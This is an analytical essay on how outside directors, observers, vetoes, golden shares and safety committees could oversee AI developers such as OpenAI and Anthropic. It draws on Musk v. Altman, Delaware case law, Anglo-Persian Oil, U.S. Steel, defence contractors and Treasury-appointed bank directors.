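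Some of the witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Toner and McCauley lost their seats after trying to remove Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The jury found for OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. But the verdict does not settle what Altman told the directors, because the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Taylor and Summers did not deny that the board had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, but they disputed how much it mattered.

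OpenAI's managers may honestly have thought they were putting a new interface on an old model. They misjudged how important the interface would be, and the directors had no chance to disagree. This makes the problem harder to solve, because a rule that managers must tell the board about every new model would not have helped. GPT-3.5 was not new, so the rule would also have to cover new ways of offering an existing model to the public.

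A more serious allegation concerned a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, said that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming facts that Musk's side still had to prove. But his point is sound, because a board that excuses false reports whenever nothing goes wrong will soon receive more of them.

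A director sometimes needs independent technical advice more than further disclosure. Zilis was troubled by a proposed deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company that had not yet shown it could produce power at scale. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed their financial interests in Helion and did not vote, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, but Zilis still thought the deal was out of line with others the board had considered.

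### Telling the appointer

A director who learns of a danger may want to tell the body that appointed her, especially if it can replace her colleagues. Delaware law gives directors a right to examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) concerned the extent of this right. Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group, belonged to an investment group that was its largest shareholder. When he challenged a financing deal that other directors had approved, the company tried to withhold its lawyers' advice from him.

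The judge, J. Travis Laster, who also decided the Trados case, called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered". A company can withhold legal advice from a director only if the director agreed to the limit in advance, the board openly formed a special committee with its own lawyers, or the director and the company are already so clearly opposed that the director cannot expect the company's lawyers to be advising her too. The third exception matters for a director who objects to a release, because a public fight with management could lose her access to legal advice when she needs it.

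Laster also wrote that when a director sits on the board as a shareholder's representative, courts generally presume that the shareholder has the same information as the director. The director can therefore usually brief the shareholder, who has to keep the information confidential. But the presumption applies only if the shareholder has a real right to fill the seat. In a 2024 case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, a Delaware judge refused to extend it to a director whom the investor Carl Icahn had nominated but the shareholders as a whole had elected.

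Anthropic's trust uses its own share to elect directors, so those directors have a good argument that they may brief the trustees. The trust's agreement with Anthropic may add limits, and it should specify what the directors may tell the trustees, because a director who has to ask the company's lawyers for permission alerts the company that she is worried.

Under English law, confidential information belongs to the company, and a nominee director has no automatic right to share it with the appointer. The company can consent to sharing, and investors usually get this consent in a shareholders' agreement before they invest. A system like EBRD's, in which directors report to the bank after each meeting, also relies on such consent in practice. A British minister who appointed a director to an AI developer without such an agreement might never learn what the director knew.

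There are good reasons for some secrecy. Zilis said that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk while she was a director. If she had, he could have used the information at a competing company. A government appointer brings different risks, since it may be one of the developer's customers, and freedom-of-information laws could expose documents in its files. By the logic of the friendly-boards model, managers also have more reason to give a director less information if they know that a ministry will read everything she receives from them.

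A sensible agreement would let the outside director share any information about serious risks to the public with a few named people at the appointer, without needing the company's permission each time. Those people would be bound by the same confidentiality rules as she is. Product designs and the details of commercial contracts could stay within the board unless they bore directly on those risks.

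### Microsoft's observer at OpenAI

Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion but had no seat on its board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only moments before the public did. After his return, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, which went to Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice-president. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made significant progress. Competition authorities were examining Microsoft's influence over OpenAI at the time.

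An observer's rights come from a contract rather than company law. The contract usually lets the company ask the observer to leave when the board discusses legal advice or a conflict with the appointer. An observer can ask questions, argue and, within the contract's limits, report back to the appointer. But unlike a director, she has no general right to demand records and normally owes the company no fiduciary duty. In 2019 a US appeals court relied partly on such differences when it held that two observers at Tibet Pharmaceuticals were not liable as directors for a misleading share offering.

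The observer seat would have given Microsoft earlier warning of ordinary business decisions. It might not have helped in November 2023, because directors who wanted to surprise the chief executive would have had good reason to meet without an observer from the company's largest investor.

Appointing an observer could still be an easy first step for a safety body. An observer from a government testing institute could learn how the board works and point out a missing test, without a director's legal duty to put the company first. But if managers stopped inviting her to the important discussions, she could do little except tell whoever appointed her. Zico Kolter has a stronger position as an observer at OpenAI, because he also chairs the safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company.

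### Getting information past the chief executive

American law already deals with this problem in accounting. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires the outside auditor, who reports directly to it. It can also hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and must give employees a confidential way to raise concerns about the accounts. Alphabet and Meta have long had to follow these rules, and Anthropic has had to since it listed its shares in November 2026. The law therefore protects directors at these companies better against false profit figures than against false safety reports.

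Armstrong and colleagues found that investors' information disadvantage shrank more at companies that had to make both their boards and their audit committees more independent. This is some reason to create a similar committee for safety, though it does not show which of the audit committee's powers made the difference.

Directors of Delaware companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already have the right to see company records. The right is legally strong, and a court can enforce it quickly, but a director has to know, or at least suspect, that a document exists before asking for it. Some managers may also respond by putting less in writing. The appointer should therefore get the company to promise specific records on set dates, such as every completed safety evaluation and a log of serious incidents, so that a director would notice if one didn't arrive.

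A technical assistant working for an outside director could read these records and check whether a summary matched the test results. Managers would worry about leaks and about the assistant later joining a competitor, but strict contracts could deal with most of that. No large AI developer is known to give an individual outside director her own technical staff. Of the missing remedies, this one would probably do the most to make information easier for outside directors to get, which Duchin and colleagues found so important.

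Direct access to the safety teams would let an outside director hear doubts that never reached a formal report. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leadership would brief its safety committee on major releases. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy went further in requiring the company, before any release that needed a full assessment, to share the underlying report and internal and outside comments on it with both the board and the trust. A company can change or drop the commitments in its own policy, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

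It would be better for outside directors to meet regularly and privately with the head of safety than to rely on briefings from the chief executive. These meetings should happen whether or not anything is wrong, so that asking for one does not look like an accusation. The head of safety would still depend on the chief executive for their job, so the company should also need the board's consent to dismiss them.

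Whistleblower channels are the remedy with the firmest legal basis at AI developers in 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January, requires the largest developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report them anonymously within the company. Developers must share these reports and their responses with their directors at least every three months, but they need not send a report to a director accused in it.

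Three months is a long time when a company might release a model next week, so an urgent report should go to at least one outside director on the same day. The channel also depends on an employee who recognises the danger and trusts the promise of anonymity, which is difficult if only five people know about the problem. The law also requires these developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A director should ask for the full assessments, since the company already has to summarise them for the state.

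Outside evaluators can give the director evidence that does not come from the company's employees. Several AI developers let government institutes and private testing groups examine some models before release. The results normally go to the company, whose managers decide how to present them to the board. No large developer is known to require that every evaluator's full report go straight to its outside directors, though this would cost almost nothing.

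Evaluators have their own reasons to soften their reports, since they need the company's permission to test its models and might not be invited back after a harsh one. The board's outside directors should therefore choose the evaluator and approve its fee, as an audit committee does with an auditor. The report should state which versions of the model the evaluator tested, how much time it had and which requests for access the company refused. Even a director who cannot judge the technical findings can recognize a problem if the evaluator asked for three weeks and got four days.

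## Votes, vetoes and safety committees

On a board of seven, a director who has read the evaluator's full report and thinks a model is unsafe normally needs three colleagues to vote with her to block its release. A company's charter can lower that number or give one person a veto. Governments have tried such rules at an oil company, a steelmaker, Chinese internet firms and American defence contractors.

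### What a minority can block

Delaware's default rules let a board act when a majority of its directors attend and a majority of those present vote in favour. On a seven-member board with every director present, a proposal needs four votes, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If a proposal needs *k* votes out of *n*, any *n* − *k* + 1 directors can block it. Four directors can block a proposal that needs four votes, three can block one that needs five, and two can block one that needs six.

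The table shows the chance that the board refuses a dangerous release if every outside director opposes it and each of the other directors independently has a 20% chance of opposing it.

| Outside directors on a board of seven | Release needs four votes | Release needs five votes | Release needs six votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 15% | 42% |
| One | 10% | 34% | 74% |
| Two | 26% | 67% | 100% |
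| Three | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Four | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One outside director makes little difference under the ordinary rule. With two outside directors, requiring a fifth vote for a release helps slightly more than adding a third. Real directors influence each other, so a respected outsider might do much better than these figures, and a resented one might do worse.

Four outside directors can also pass a resolution, such as an order for another safety test, which a blocking minority cannot do. A requirement for extra votes should therefore apply only to named decisions. If every decision needed six votes, two managers on the board could block a larger security budget. Requiring extra votes helps only when a release needs the board's approval. If managers may release a model unless the board stops them, requiring five votes makes the release harder to stop.

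A valid meeting needs only four of the seven directors, and three of those four can approve a release. Two outside directors cannot prevent this by staying away, because the other five can still meet. Some investors' agreements solve this by making a meeting invalid unless the investor's director attends. She can then stop a decision by leaving, but this also stops all other business, so these agreements often allow a second meeting to go ahead without her.

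A committee can give a minority more influence. If two outside directors sit on a safety committee of three, they control it even though the other five directors outnumber them on the full board. A Delaware board can give a committee most of its powers, but it can usually take them back. If the committee refused a proposal, four of the seven directors could vote to dissolve it immediately, unless the charter or an agreement with the appointer protected it.

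The simplest way to create a veto is to make a decision a reserved matter, which means it needs the consent of a named director or shareholder. A director must give or withhold consent for the company's benefit, whereas a shareholder can generally consider its own interests. A government that wants to protect the public should therefore attach the veto to a share rather than a board seat.

Senator Bernie Sanders instead wants to transfer half the stock of the leading AI companies to a public fund, according to American Action Forum's *AI*, an analysis by a think tank that opposes the idea. The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens. At Anthropic, this might give the government less power than half the stock suggests. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so half of the Class A shares would carry only about a quarter.

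### The Treasury's promise to Anglo-Persian Oil

In May 1914 the British government agreed to invest in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, to secure fuel for the navy. The Spectator (1914) reported that the government would buy £2 million of ordinary shares, along with smaller amounts of other securities. This gave it 53% of the shares, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. It also gained two seats on the board. A minister told Parliament that the Admiralty filled one and the Treasury the other (Hansard, 1918).

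Either of these directors could veto any resolution of the board or its committees, and both were entitled to sit on every committee. A Treasury letter of 20 May 1914, which Hansard (1929) printed in full, explained how the government meant to use the veto. The other directors could appeal to the Treasury and the Admiralty, and no veto would take effect until both departments had considered the question.

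The Treasury thought narrowing the veto itself would be neither prudent nor practicable. It promised instead to use the power only on general policy. Its examples were matters affecting foreign, naval or military policy, a sale of the company, control of new drilling sites, and oil sales that might endanger the navy's supply. It also promised to interfere in ordinary business only as far as these matters required, but it declined to make its promises binding.

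The letter stayed unpublished for 15 years. In 1929 some people wanted the government to use its position to force the company to lower petrol prices. The prime minister refused, citing the assurance that the veto was only for general policy. He had also concluded that the prices were reasonable, so the assurance may not have been what restrained him. The government is not known to have ever formally used the veto.

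A veto holder with such broad power can still influence managers, who may drop a plan before it reaches a vote. But a veto can only stop a resolution, as the company's later history shows. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, after the company had long resisted giving Iran a larger share of the profits. This was clearly a question of foreign policy, but the veto could not make the company offer better terms. An appointer with a veto at an AI developer would have the same difficulty if managers were spending too little on security.

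### A steel mill in Illinois

In June 2025 the US government allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel, on condition that the president received a golden share. Fortune (2025) reported that U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close factories. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, a summary by the law firm Weil, adds reductions in promised investment to the list and notes that the security agreement behind the share is not public. According to S&P Global, Donald Trump or someone he chooses gives the consent while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments give it at other times.

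The share also lets the government appoint one director. Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*, gave the seat to David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and the consent rights to William Kimmitt, an under secretary there. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025) explains that these rights let Kimmitt veto a factory closure.

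Whoever appoints a director to an AI developer could copy this division of labour. The director would hear about plans early and owe the usual duties to the company, while an official outside the company could refuse consent to a plan in the public interest. The two would need an agreement that let the director tell the official what she learned. They would also need more secure positions than Shapiro and Kimmitt, whom the president can replace at any time.

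The government appears to have used the share before either man had his post. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly warned the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to prevent it, and the company dropped the plan within weeks.

A threat was enough in this case partly because hundreds of steelworkers knew about the plan and could tell the public. Far fewer people would notice if an AI developer started using an untested model inside the company. An official with a veto over that decision would depend on the director, or on a whistleblower, to find out about it.

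### One per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit

In April 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the main Chinese unit of TikTok's owner. The buyer received one of the unit's three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, who had worked for China's internet regulator. According to press reports about the unit's charter, the state's representative has a say in strategy, investment, mergers and executives' pay, and can choose who is in charge of controlling content.

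The right to choose that person probably matters more than the board seat, because the other two directors can outvote Wu. The social media company Weibo accepted similar terms in 2020. It told American investors that a state-owned shareholder with 1% of a subsidiary could appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future financing.

ByteDance says that Chinese law required the stake for a news licence and that the arrangement does not affect its business abroad. There is no public record of Wu or Weibo's state director blocking a decision, and a record of compliance would be hard to interpret. In 2018, three years before the state bought its stake, regulators made ByteDance close a popular app for sharing jokes. A company that knows its regulator can shut down a product has good reason to listen to the regulator's director, whatever powers the charter gives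 that director.

These arrangements mainly restrict what companies let people read and watch, so they are little evidence of whether a state director would stop a dangerous AI model. They do suggest that anyone who appoints a single director should also ask for control over a key job, which at an AI developer would be head of safety.

### Guarding secrets at foreign-owned defence contractors

The United States has much more experience with government-approved directors in the defence industry. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, counted 393 companies that had them. A foreign company that buys an American contractor with classified work must accept limits on its control. Under a common arrangement called a special security agreement, the owner keeps a director on the board, but outside directors approved by the Defense Department must outnumber the owner's.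 In stricter cases, the owner hands nearly all its votes to approved American citizens, known as proxy holders.

The owner chooses the outside directors, who need a security clearance and must have no earlier ties to the company. The owner cannot dismiss them without the department's approval, and one former senior official told Verstein that he or she knew of no removals in five years. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) lists the difficulty of removing such directors, who may complain to the government, as a practical problem for companies. That difficulty is an advantage for anyone appointing directors to oversee safety.

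The department's standard agreements also address the conflict of duties that other nominees face. They state that an outside director satisfies her duties to the company by acting in a way she believes serves the national interest.

The directors do much of their work through a permanent board committee called the government security committee. Federal rules in the eCFR make it responsible for protecting classified information and for having violations investigated and reported. The company's security officer advises the committee, and management cannot appoint or replace that officer unless the committee's chair agrees. The committee meets with the government at least once a year and submits a report describing every breach of the agreement, deliberate or not.

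In practice, many of these directors did very little. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined 14 companies for its report *Defense Industrial Security* (1996). Directors or proxy holders took an active part in both management and security at only two. At six, their monitoring ranged from limited to almost nonexistent. They received between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, usually for attending four meetings.

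Most of the directors left security to the security officer, who worked for the company and often knew little about its defence projects. The officer even decided which engineers from the foreign owner could visit. At one company, the owner's representatives made 236 visits in a year, lasting about a week on average. When officials suggested closer monitoring at two companies, some directors flatly refused. They said they had held important positions in government and industry and did not see detailed oversight as their role.

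In one case with a better outcome, a company's president overruled a security officer who wanted a new control. The officer complained to the outside directors, who agreed and ordered the change. They protected the officer by letting the managers believe the idea had come from the directors. A safety researcher at an AI developer might need the same discretion.

Other cases showed how an owner could get its way without votes. One foreign parent rejected its contractor's strategic plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included more cooperation with the parent. Another had lent its contractor more than the contractor was worth. Proxy holders controlled the votes at both contractors, but the contractors still needed their parents' goodwill or money. An AI developer that depends on a few suppliers for computing power could have a similar problem, even if most of its directors are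 safety-minded.

At a third company, one proxy holder was also the part-time chief executive and earned about $272,000 a year, compared with a proxy holder's fee of $50,000. When investigators looked into possible violations there, the proxy holders would not let them interview employees unsupervised, citing their duty to the company.

If an outside director neglected the job, the department's only remedy under a special security agreement was to end the whole agreement, which would have taken away the company's clearance and stopped all its classified work. GAO recommended giving the department the power to make such a director resign. It also recommended requiring a yearly statement of independence from each director, but the department thought this unnecessary, and GAO later recorded that recommendation as not implemented.

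The department did not monitor the system closely either. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) found that the agency in charge did not know how many contractors were operating under protective measures or how well they were complying overall.

It is hard to tell whether the directors improved security. GAO did not try to find out if any secrets had leaked, and its sample of 14 companies was not random. According to figures Verstein cites, 19% of the foreign-owned companies received a "commendable" inspection rating in 2014, compared with 17% of defence facilities in 2012. But in an earlier report, 1.7% of the foreign-owned companies had poor ratings, compared with 0.7% of the others. The government also inspects the foreign-owned companies more closely, which might explain any good results.

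Even so, GAO's findings suggest that formal power is not enough. The directors had a clear task, were hard to dismiss and often held most of the seats, yet many of them only attended the meetings. Whoever appoints directors to an AI developer's board should put specific duties in their contracts, such as interviewing a few safety researchers every month, and be able to replace a director who doesn't perform them.

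### Which AI decisions reach the board

A vote or veto is useful only for decisions that must go to the board. The table shows where a board would probably encounter five risky decisions at an AI developer, and which power would help an outside director with each.

| Decision | Where the board would probably see it | Useful power |
|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model | In a request for money for chips and data centres, long before training starts | Consent for any training run above a set amount of computing power |
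| Using a new model inside the company | Often nowhere | Consent before anyone outside the testing team uses it |
| Releasing a model | In a briefing or a safety committee's review | Power to delay |
| Spending on security | As part of the annual budget | A board majority, or a minimum amount fixed by contract |
| Changing the safety framework | In a vote, if company policy requires one | A higher voting requirement, or the appointer's consent |

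Training is hard to oversee because the board commits the money so early. Requiring consent for each large training run would give an outside director another chance to object, though at that stage she would have only forecasts of the model's abilities.

A veto is less useful for security, where the danger comes from failing to act. A director can use it to reject an inadequate security budget, but she cannot write a better one, and the company may keep operating under last year's. To get a better budget, she needs a majority or a promise that the appointer obtained in advance.

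### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's policy

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest published power over releases at a large AI developer. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the safety concerns. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general in October 2025, the committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

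This last part is valuable because the thresholds may be wrong. A director who could object only when a model crossed a threshold would be unable to act when a model posed a new kind of danger nobody had thought to measure.

The published terms clearly let the committee stop releases, but it is less clear that they let it stop OpenAI from using a model internally or starting a training run. The terms also do not require the committee's approval for every release. The committee had four members when the terms took effect. If it follows the usual majority rule, two worried members could not halt a release that the other two supported. The same two could block it if every release needed the committee's approval.

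Three of the committee's four members also sat on the company's board, so they had some responsibility for the business that a delay would hurt. Still, the committee belongs to the foundation, so the company's directors cannot abolish it on their own.

Anthropic gives its board less direct control over releases. Under the October 2024 version of its responsible scaling policy, which sets out how it tests models and protects against their dangers, the chief executive and another executive decided whether to release a model and did not need the board's approval. The board did have to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust.

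Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, two months before the trust's directors first held a majority. Under the new version, it appears that managers still decide about models and the board still approves changes to the rules.

The trust's directors can therefore refuse to weaken the policy when all four of their seats are filled, but they could lose that power if a seat is vacant, just as they could in a vote on a release.

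A stable policy is of limited use if managers decide how to apply it. Suppose the policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can substantially help someone build a weapon. The board can stop managers from deleting that requirement, but managers still judge whether the latest test results show substantial help. OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release, and Anthropic's board could give its outside directors the same power for such borderline cases.

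### A safety committee required by law

OpenAI chose to create its committee, and another developer might not. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want state law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee, modelled on the audit committee of a listed company. They see the departure of OpenAI's leading safety researchers in 2024 as a sign that the company's unusual structure was not working.

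The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety. It would follow research on the risks, have the company audited regularly and recommend compliance rules to the board. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents start-up investors, could keep a list of willing candidates on its website. They admit the committee would be expensive for a young company, but think the danger justifies the cost.

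The experts would clearly improve most boards. On a board of seven, three experts would need only one more vote to defeat a release. But the proposal does not let the committee block anything itself. Its members would be independent directors rather than externally appointed ones, so the board or its investors would presumably choose them. Founders who wanted a committee that rarely objected could look for three agreeable experts, and a list kept by the investors' own association would not prevent that.

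Developers could also escape a state rule by registering elsewhere, the weakness Hirschtick saw in Stone's plan. A federal law would avoid this. It could also let a public body choose at least one committee member and require the committee's approval before a release, which would make the committee much harder to ignore than the one Fan and Nguyen propose.

### Evasion and overreach

A serious objection to all these vetoes is that managers can find a way around a veto that covers only a short list of decisions, but if it covers everything, the holder will hardly ever dare to use it.

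Granite City illustrates the first problem. U.S. Steel reportedly meant to keep paying the mill's 800 or so workers after it stopped processing steel, so it could have argued that it was not closing the plant. An AI developer could similarly try to avoid a veto by calling a release a "research preview", offering it to a million selected customers, or adding new abilities to an old model in small updates. A veto that covered only new models would not have applied to the launch of ChatGPT.

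An outside director's veto should depend on what a model can do and who can use it, not on what the company calls it. The veto could cover any change that gives people outside the testing team access to abilities the director has not reviewed. Managers would still argue about borderline cases, so the director should decide whether the veto applies, subject to a quick appeal.

The British and American governments had powers that were too blunt. Britain could veto any resolution at Anglo-Persian, but the Treasury immediately promised not to veto most of them. The US Defense Department could punish an inactive director only by stopping the company's classified work. A director of an AI company who could only block a release permanently would probably hesitate too, especially if she was unsure about the danger.

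A temporary hold would be easier to use. Suppose an outside director could delay a release by 30 days for a test of her choosing. In the earlier example, the release would earn $1 billion but might cause $500 billion of damage. If that profit came evenly over a year, a month's delay would cost about $83 million. If the test would prevent one accident in five, the delay would be worth its cost whenever the chance of an accident was above about 0.08%. At a 1% chance, the delay would prevent $1 billion of expected damage.

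After 30 days, the company could go ahead unless the appointer extended the hold. This resembles the appeal at Anglo-Persian, except that the appointer's silence would favour the company. The appointer would have to justify an extension in writing, and the director could not place a second hold on the same model without new evidence. These limits would stop her from blocking a product indefinitely with a series of small objections. They would also make a hold seem less like an accusation, so she might use it before she was certain.

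A month's delay is expensive if a competitor uses the time to win customers. An appointer with directors at several developers could reduce this problem by requiring the same test from all of them. American Action Forum warns that a government with seats across the industry would manage the companies as a group and weaken competition between them. That is a good reason to bar these directors from sharing information about prices, customers or product plans with each other, while still letting them share safety findings.

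## Directors imposed on banks in trouble

An outside body can hold a conditional seat on a company's board, meaning a right to appoint a director only if the company breaks a stated condition, for example by missing a payment. Stone's special public directors for repeat offenders would have worked similarly. Founders may accept a conditional seat more readily than a permanent one because they can avoid the appointment by keeping their promises. The threat of an appointment may also improve their behaviour if they dislike outside directors enough.

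During the financial crisis, the US Treasury invested almost $205 billion in 707 banks under its Capital Purchase Program between October 2008 and December 2009, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2014). It mostly bought preferred shares, which normally carry no vote but pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two voting directors.

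### From a missed dividend to a board seat

A bank that skipped a dividend broke no law, because a company's board decides whether to pay one. But the consequences grew with each missed payment, according to *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021), the draft of the main study of this clause.

| Missed payments | Consequence |
|---|---|
| One | The bank cannot pay dividends to its ordinary shareholders |
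| Three | The Treasury monitors the bank more closely |
| Five | The Treasury can ask to send an observer to board meetings, but the bank can refuse |
| Six | The Treasury can appoint up to two directors |

Missing six quarterly payments takes well over a year. For most banks, the Treasury's right then lasted until the bank had paid all its missed dividends.

Treasury officials told Mücke and colleagues that they had included the clause simply to follow industry practice, and Mondaq's *The TARP Capital Purchase Program* compares it to a New York Stock Exchange rule on preferred shares. The officials realised that they needed a way to choose directors only when the first banks became eligible, and they had to develop one almost from scratch. They announced the first appointments, at two banks, in July 2011.

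The Treasury chose the directors from lists that search firms drew up. According to the US Treasury's *Frequently Asked Questions Capital Purchase Program (CPP)*, these directors were not government employees and did not represent the Treasury. The bank paid them, they owed its shareholders the same duties as any other director, and they could not force it to pay a dividend. Tor and Stovall found in *SNL Report* in 2013 that most of them had spent more than 20 years in banking. The Treasury thus avoided a weakness of the politically governed banks in Germany and Spain, where many board members knew little about finance.

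### How the threat changed banks' behaviour

Mücke and colleagues start with a simple model of a bank manager who values control. The manager enjoys a private benefit, such as generous pay or freedom from awkward questions, as long as the board has no government directors. In each period the manager can work harder to find the money for the dividend, but each increase in effort is more burdensome than the last. After a set number of missed payments, government directors join the board and the manager permanently loses the private benefit.

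Let *Vₙ* be the value to the manager of running a bank that has missed *n* payments. The manager's best choice of effort gives the bank this chance of paying the next dividend:

*e* = *β*(*Vₙ* − *Vₙ₊₁*) / *k*

Here *β* is the weight the manager gives to the next period compared with this one, and *k* measures how burdensome effort is. The chance of paying therefore depends on how much the manager would lose from one more missed payment. Suppose the sixth miss would cost the manager $3 million in future benefits, but the third would cost only $500,000 because there is still time to recover. The manager would then be six times as likely to pay to avoid the sixth miss as to avoid the third. Past the limit, the manager has no future benefits left to protect and stops paying.

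Real banks behaved somewhat like this. The table gives the 2021 draft's figures for the average change in a bank's number of missed payments over the next quarter.

| Missed payments so far | Average rise in the next quarter |
|---|---|
| One to three | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Four | 0.64 |
| Five | 0.42 |
| Six | 0.77 |

Missing a dividend adds one to the total, paying it adds nothing, and paying off old dividends lowers the total. The low figure at five means that banks one unpaid dividend short of the threshold were much more likely to pay or catch up. After six, they went back to missing payments about as often as before. The model predicts that they would stop paying altogether, but it leaves out the option of ending the Treasury's right by paying everything owed.

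The same pattern appears in a count of each bank's missed payments at the end of each quarter. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Pezone, 2023), which summarizes a later version of the study, reports that the number of cases fell by only 3.4% from four missed payments to five, but by 24% from five to six.

Banks became more likely to pay just before the limit, and selection is a poor explanation for this. Banks that miss many payments are usually weaker than banks that miss a few, so selection should make them less likely to pay as the total rises. A single event did not cause the pattern either, because the first bank reached five missed payments in early 2010 and the last about four years later. The result also held after Mücke and colleagues controlled for banks' size, profits, bad loans and capital. No other penalty began at six missed payments. Banks' greater likelihood of paying after four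 missed payments may partly reflect a wish to avoid an observer, but that cannot explain the larger increase after five.

Despite the threat, 162 banks still missed at least six payments. A threat can change only what managers are willing to do, and many of these banks probably did not have the money. Regulators can also forbid a weak bank to pay dividends, GAO notes, in which case its managers have no choice.

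In 2013 the Treasury announced that it had abandoned its policy of appointing directors. According to Pezone, banks that had missed fewer than six payments then let their capital ratios fall. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, so the threat of an appointed director may have been making these banks safer as well as more likely to pay on time. This evidence is weaker than the pattern at five missed payments because it depends on a single date, when the economy was recovering and many banks were leaving the program.

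Mücke and colleagues also examined the effect of Citigroup's chairman forcing out the chief executive, Vikram Pandit, in October 2012. The Treasury had not formally chosen the chairman, but he had joined the board in a shake-up that Citigroup accepted in return for government help. In the two years before Pandit left, two banks eligible for Treasury directors bought back their shares and left the program, compared with fifteen in the two years after.

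Pandit's fate may have frightened other chief executives, but these banks also had a financial reason to leave. The dividend they owed the Treasury was due to rise from 5% to 9% after five years, which was late 2013 for the earliest investments. Of the 72 banks that answered a GAO questionnaire, 37 said the increase affected their efforts to leave the program or buy back the Treasury's securities.

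### Results at the banks that received directors

Managers might have been right to avoid Treasury directors if those directors had damaged the banks. To find out whether they had, Mücke and colleagues studied the 16 banks, out of 162 eligible, where the Treasury made a total of 26 director appointments.

The banks with new directors were larger than the others, so a direct comparison would mislead. Mücke and colleagues matched each one with up to four other banks in the program that had never received a Treasury director. They estimated each bank's chance of getting a Treasury director based on its size, its capital, its ratio of loans to deposits, and whether its shares traded publicly. They accepted a match only if the two banks' estimates were within 2.5 percentage points of each other. Twelve of the 16 banks had a match.

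The study then compared changes over time at banks with a new director and at their matches. If bad loans fell from 12% to 6% of all loans at a bank with a new director, and from 10% to 7% at its matches, the estimated effect of the appointment would be a fall of three percentage points.

The next table gives the results in percentage points. The main comparison comes from the 2021 draft, and the two checks come from the appendix to the published article. One check uses only banks that had also missed six payments, and the other also matches banks on their earlier results.

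| Measure | Main comparison | Only banks with six missed payments | Matched on earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans as a share of all loans | −3.4 | −4.6 | −3.7 |
| Profit as a share of assets | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Profit as a share of shareholders' equity | +14.0 | +12.1 | +16.5 |
| Capital relative to risk | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

In the draft, chief executives' pay also fell by about a quarter compared with the matched banks, although the executives were no more likely to lose their jobs. The fall in pay is some evidence that managers had a selfish reason to avoid these directors. The banks also seemed to manipulate their reported profits less, but that result was no longer statistically clear when the comparison included only banks with six missed payments.

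The draft said that the appointments "led to" better performance, but the abstract of the published article, *The Carrot and the Stick* (2024), says only that they "were associated with" it. The weaker wording is right, because the Treasury did not choose banks at random. It gave priority to banks in which it had invested more than $25 million, but it also considered how much new directors could contribute and whether it could find suitable people. Because it used reports from its boardroom observers to decide, it may have picked banks that the observers thought could be fixed, and matching banks on their published accounts cannot correct for that.

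The banks with new directors also started with somewhat worse loans and profits, so they had more room to recover. Matching banks on earlier results deals with much of this problem, but a large difference remained in profit as a share of equity. The two groups had followed similar trends until the directors arrived, so the recovery did not begin before then.

Twelve banks is also a small sample, so one remarkable recovery could change the average a lot. Returns varied widely among the nine publicly traded banks with Treasury directors. According to SNL Financial's *Total stock returns after the Treasury appointed directors to boards*, by March 2013 Centrue Financial had returned 360% since Treasury first appointed a director to its board, while First Security Group had lost 22%. The median return was 50%, compared with 28% for an index of bank shares. Tor and Stovall note that two of the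 strong performers, Citizens Republic and PremierWest, rose after agreeing to sell themselves to larger banks. Their new directors may have encouraged those sales, but the buyers' money also helped raise the share prices.

The study also left out banks that had filed for bankruptcy, to avoid counting banks that could not pay. This makes sense for studying the threat, but it makes the directors look better if some of their banks failed. The comparison omitted four banks with Treasury directors. Two of them, First Banks and Anchor BanCorp Wisconsin, had repeatedly tried and failed to raise capital by April 2013.

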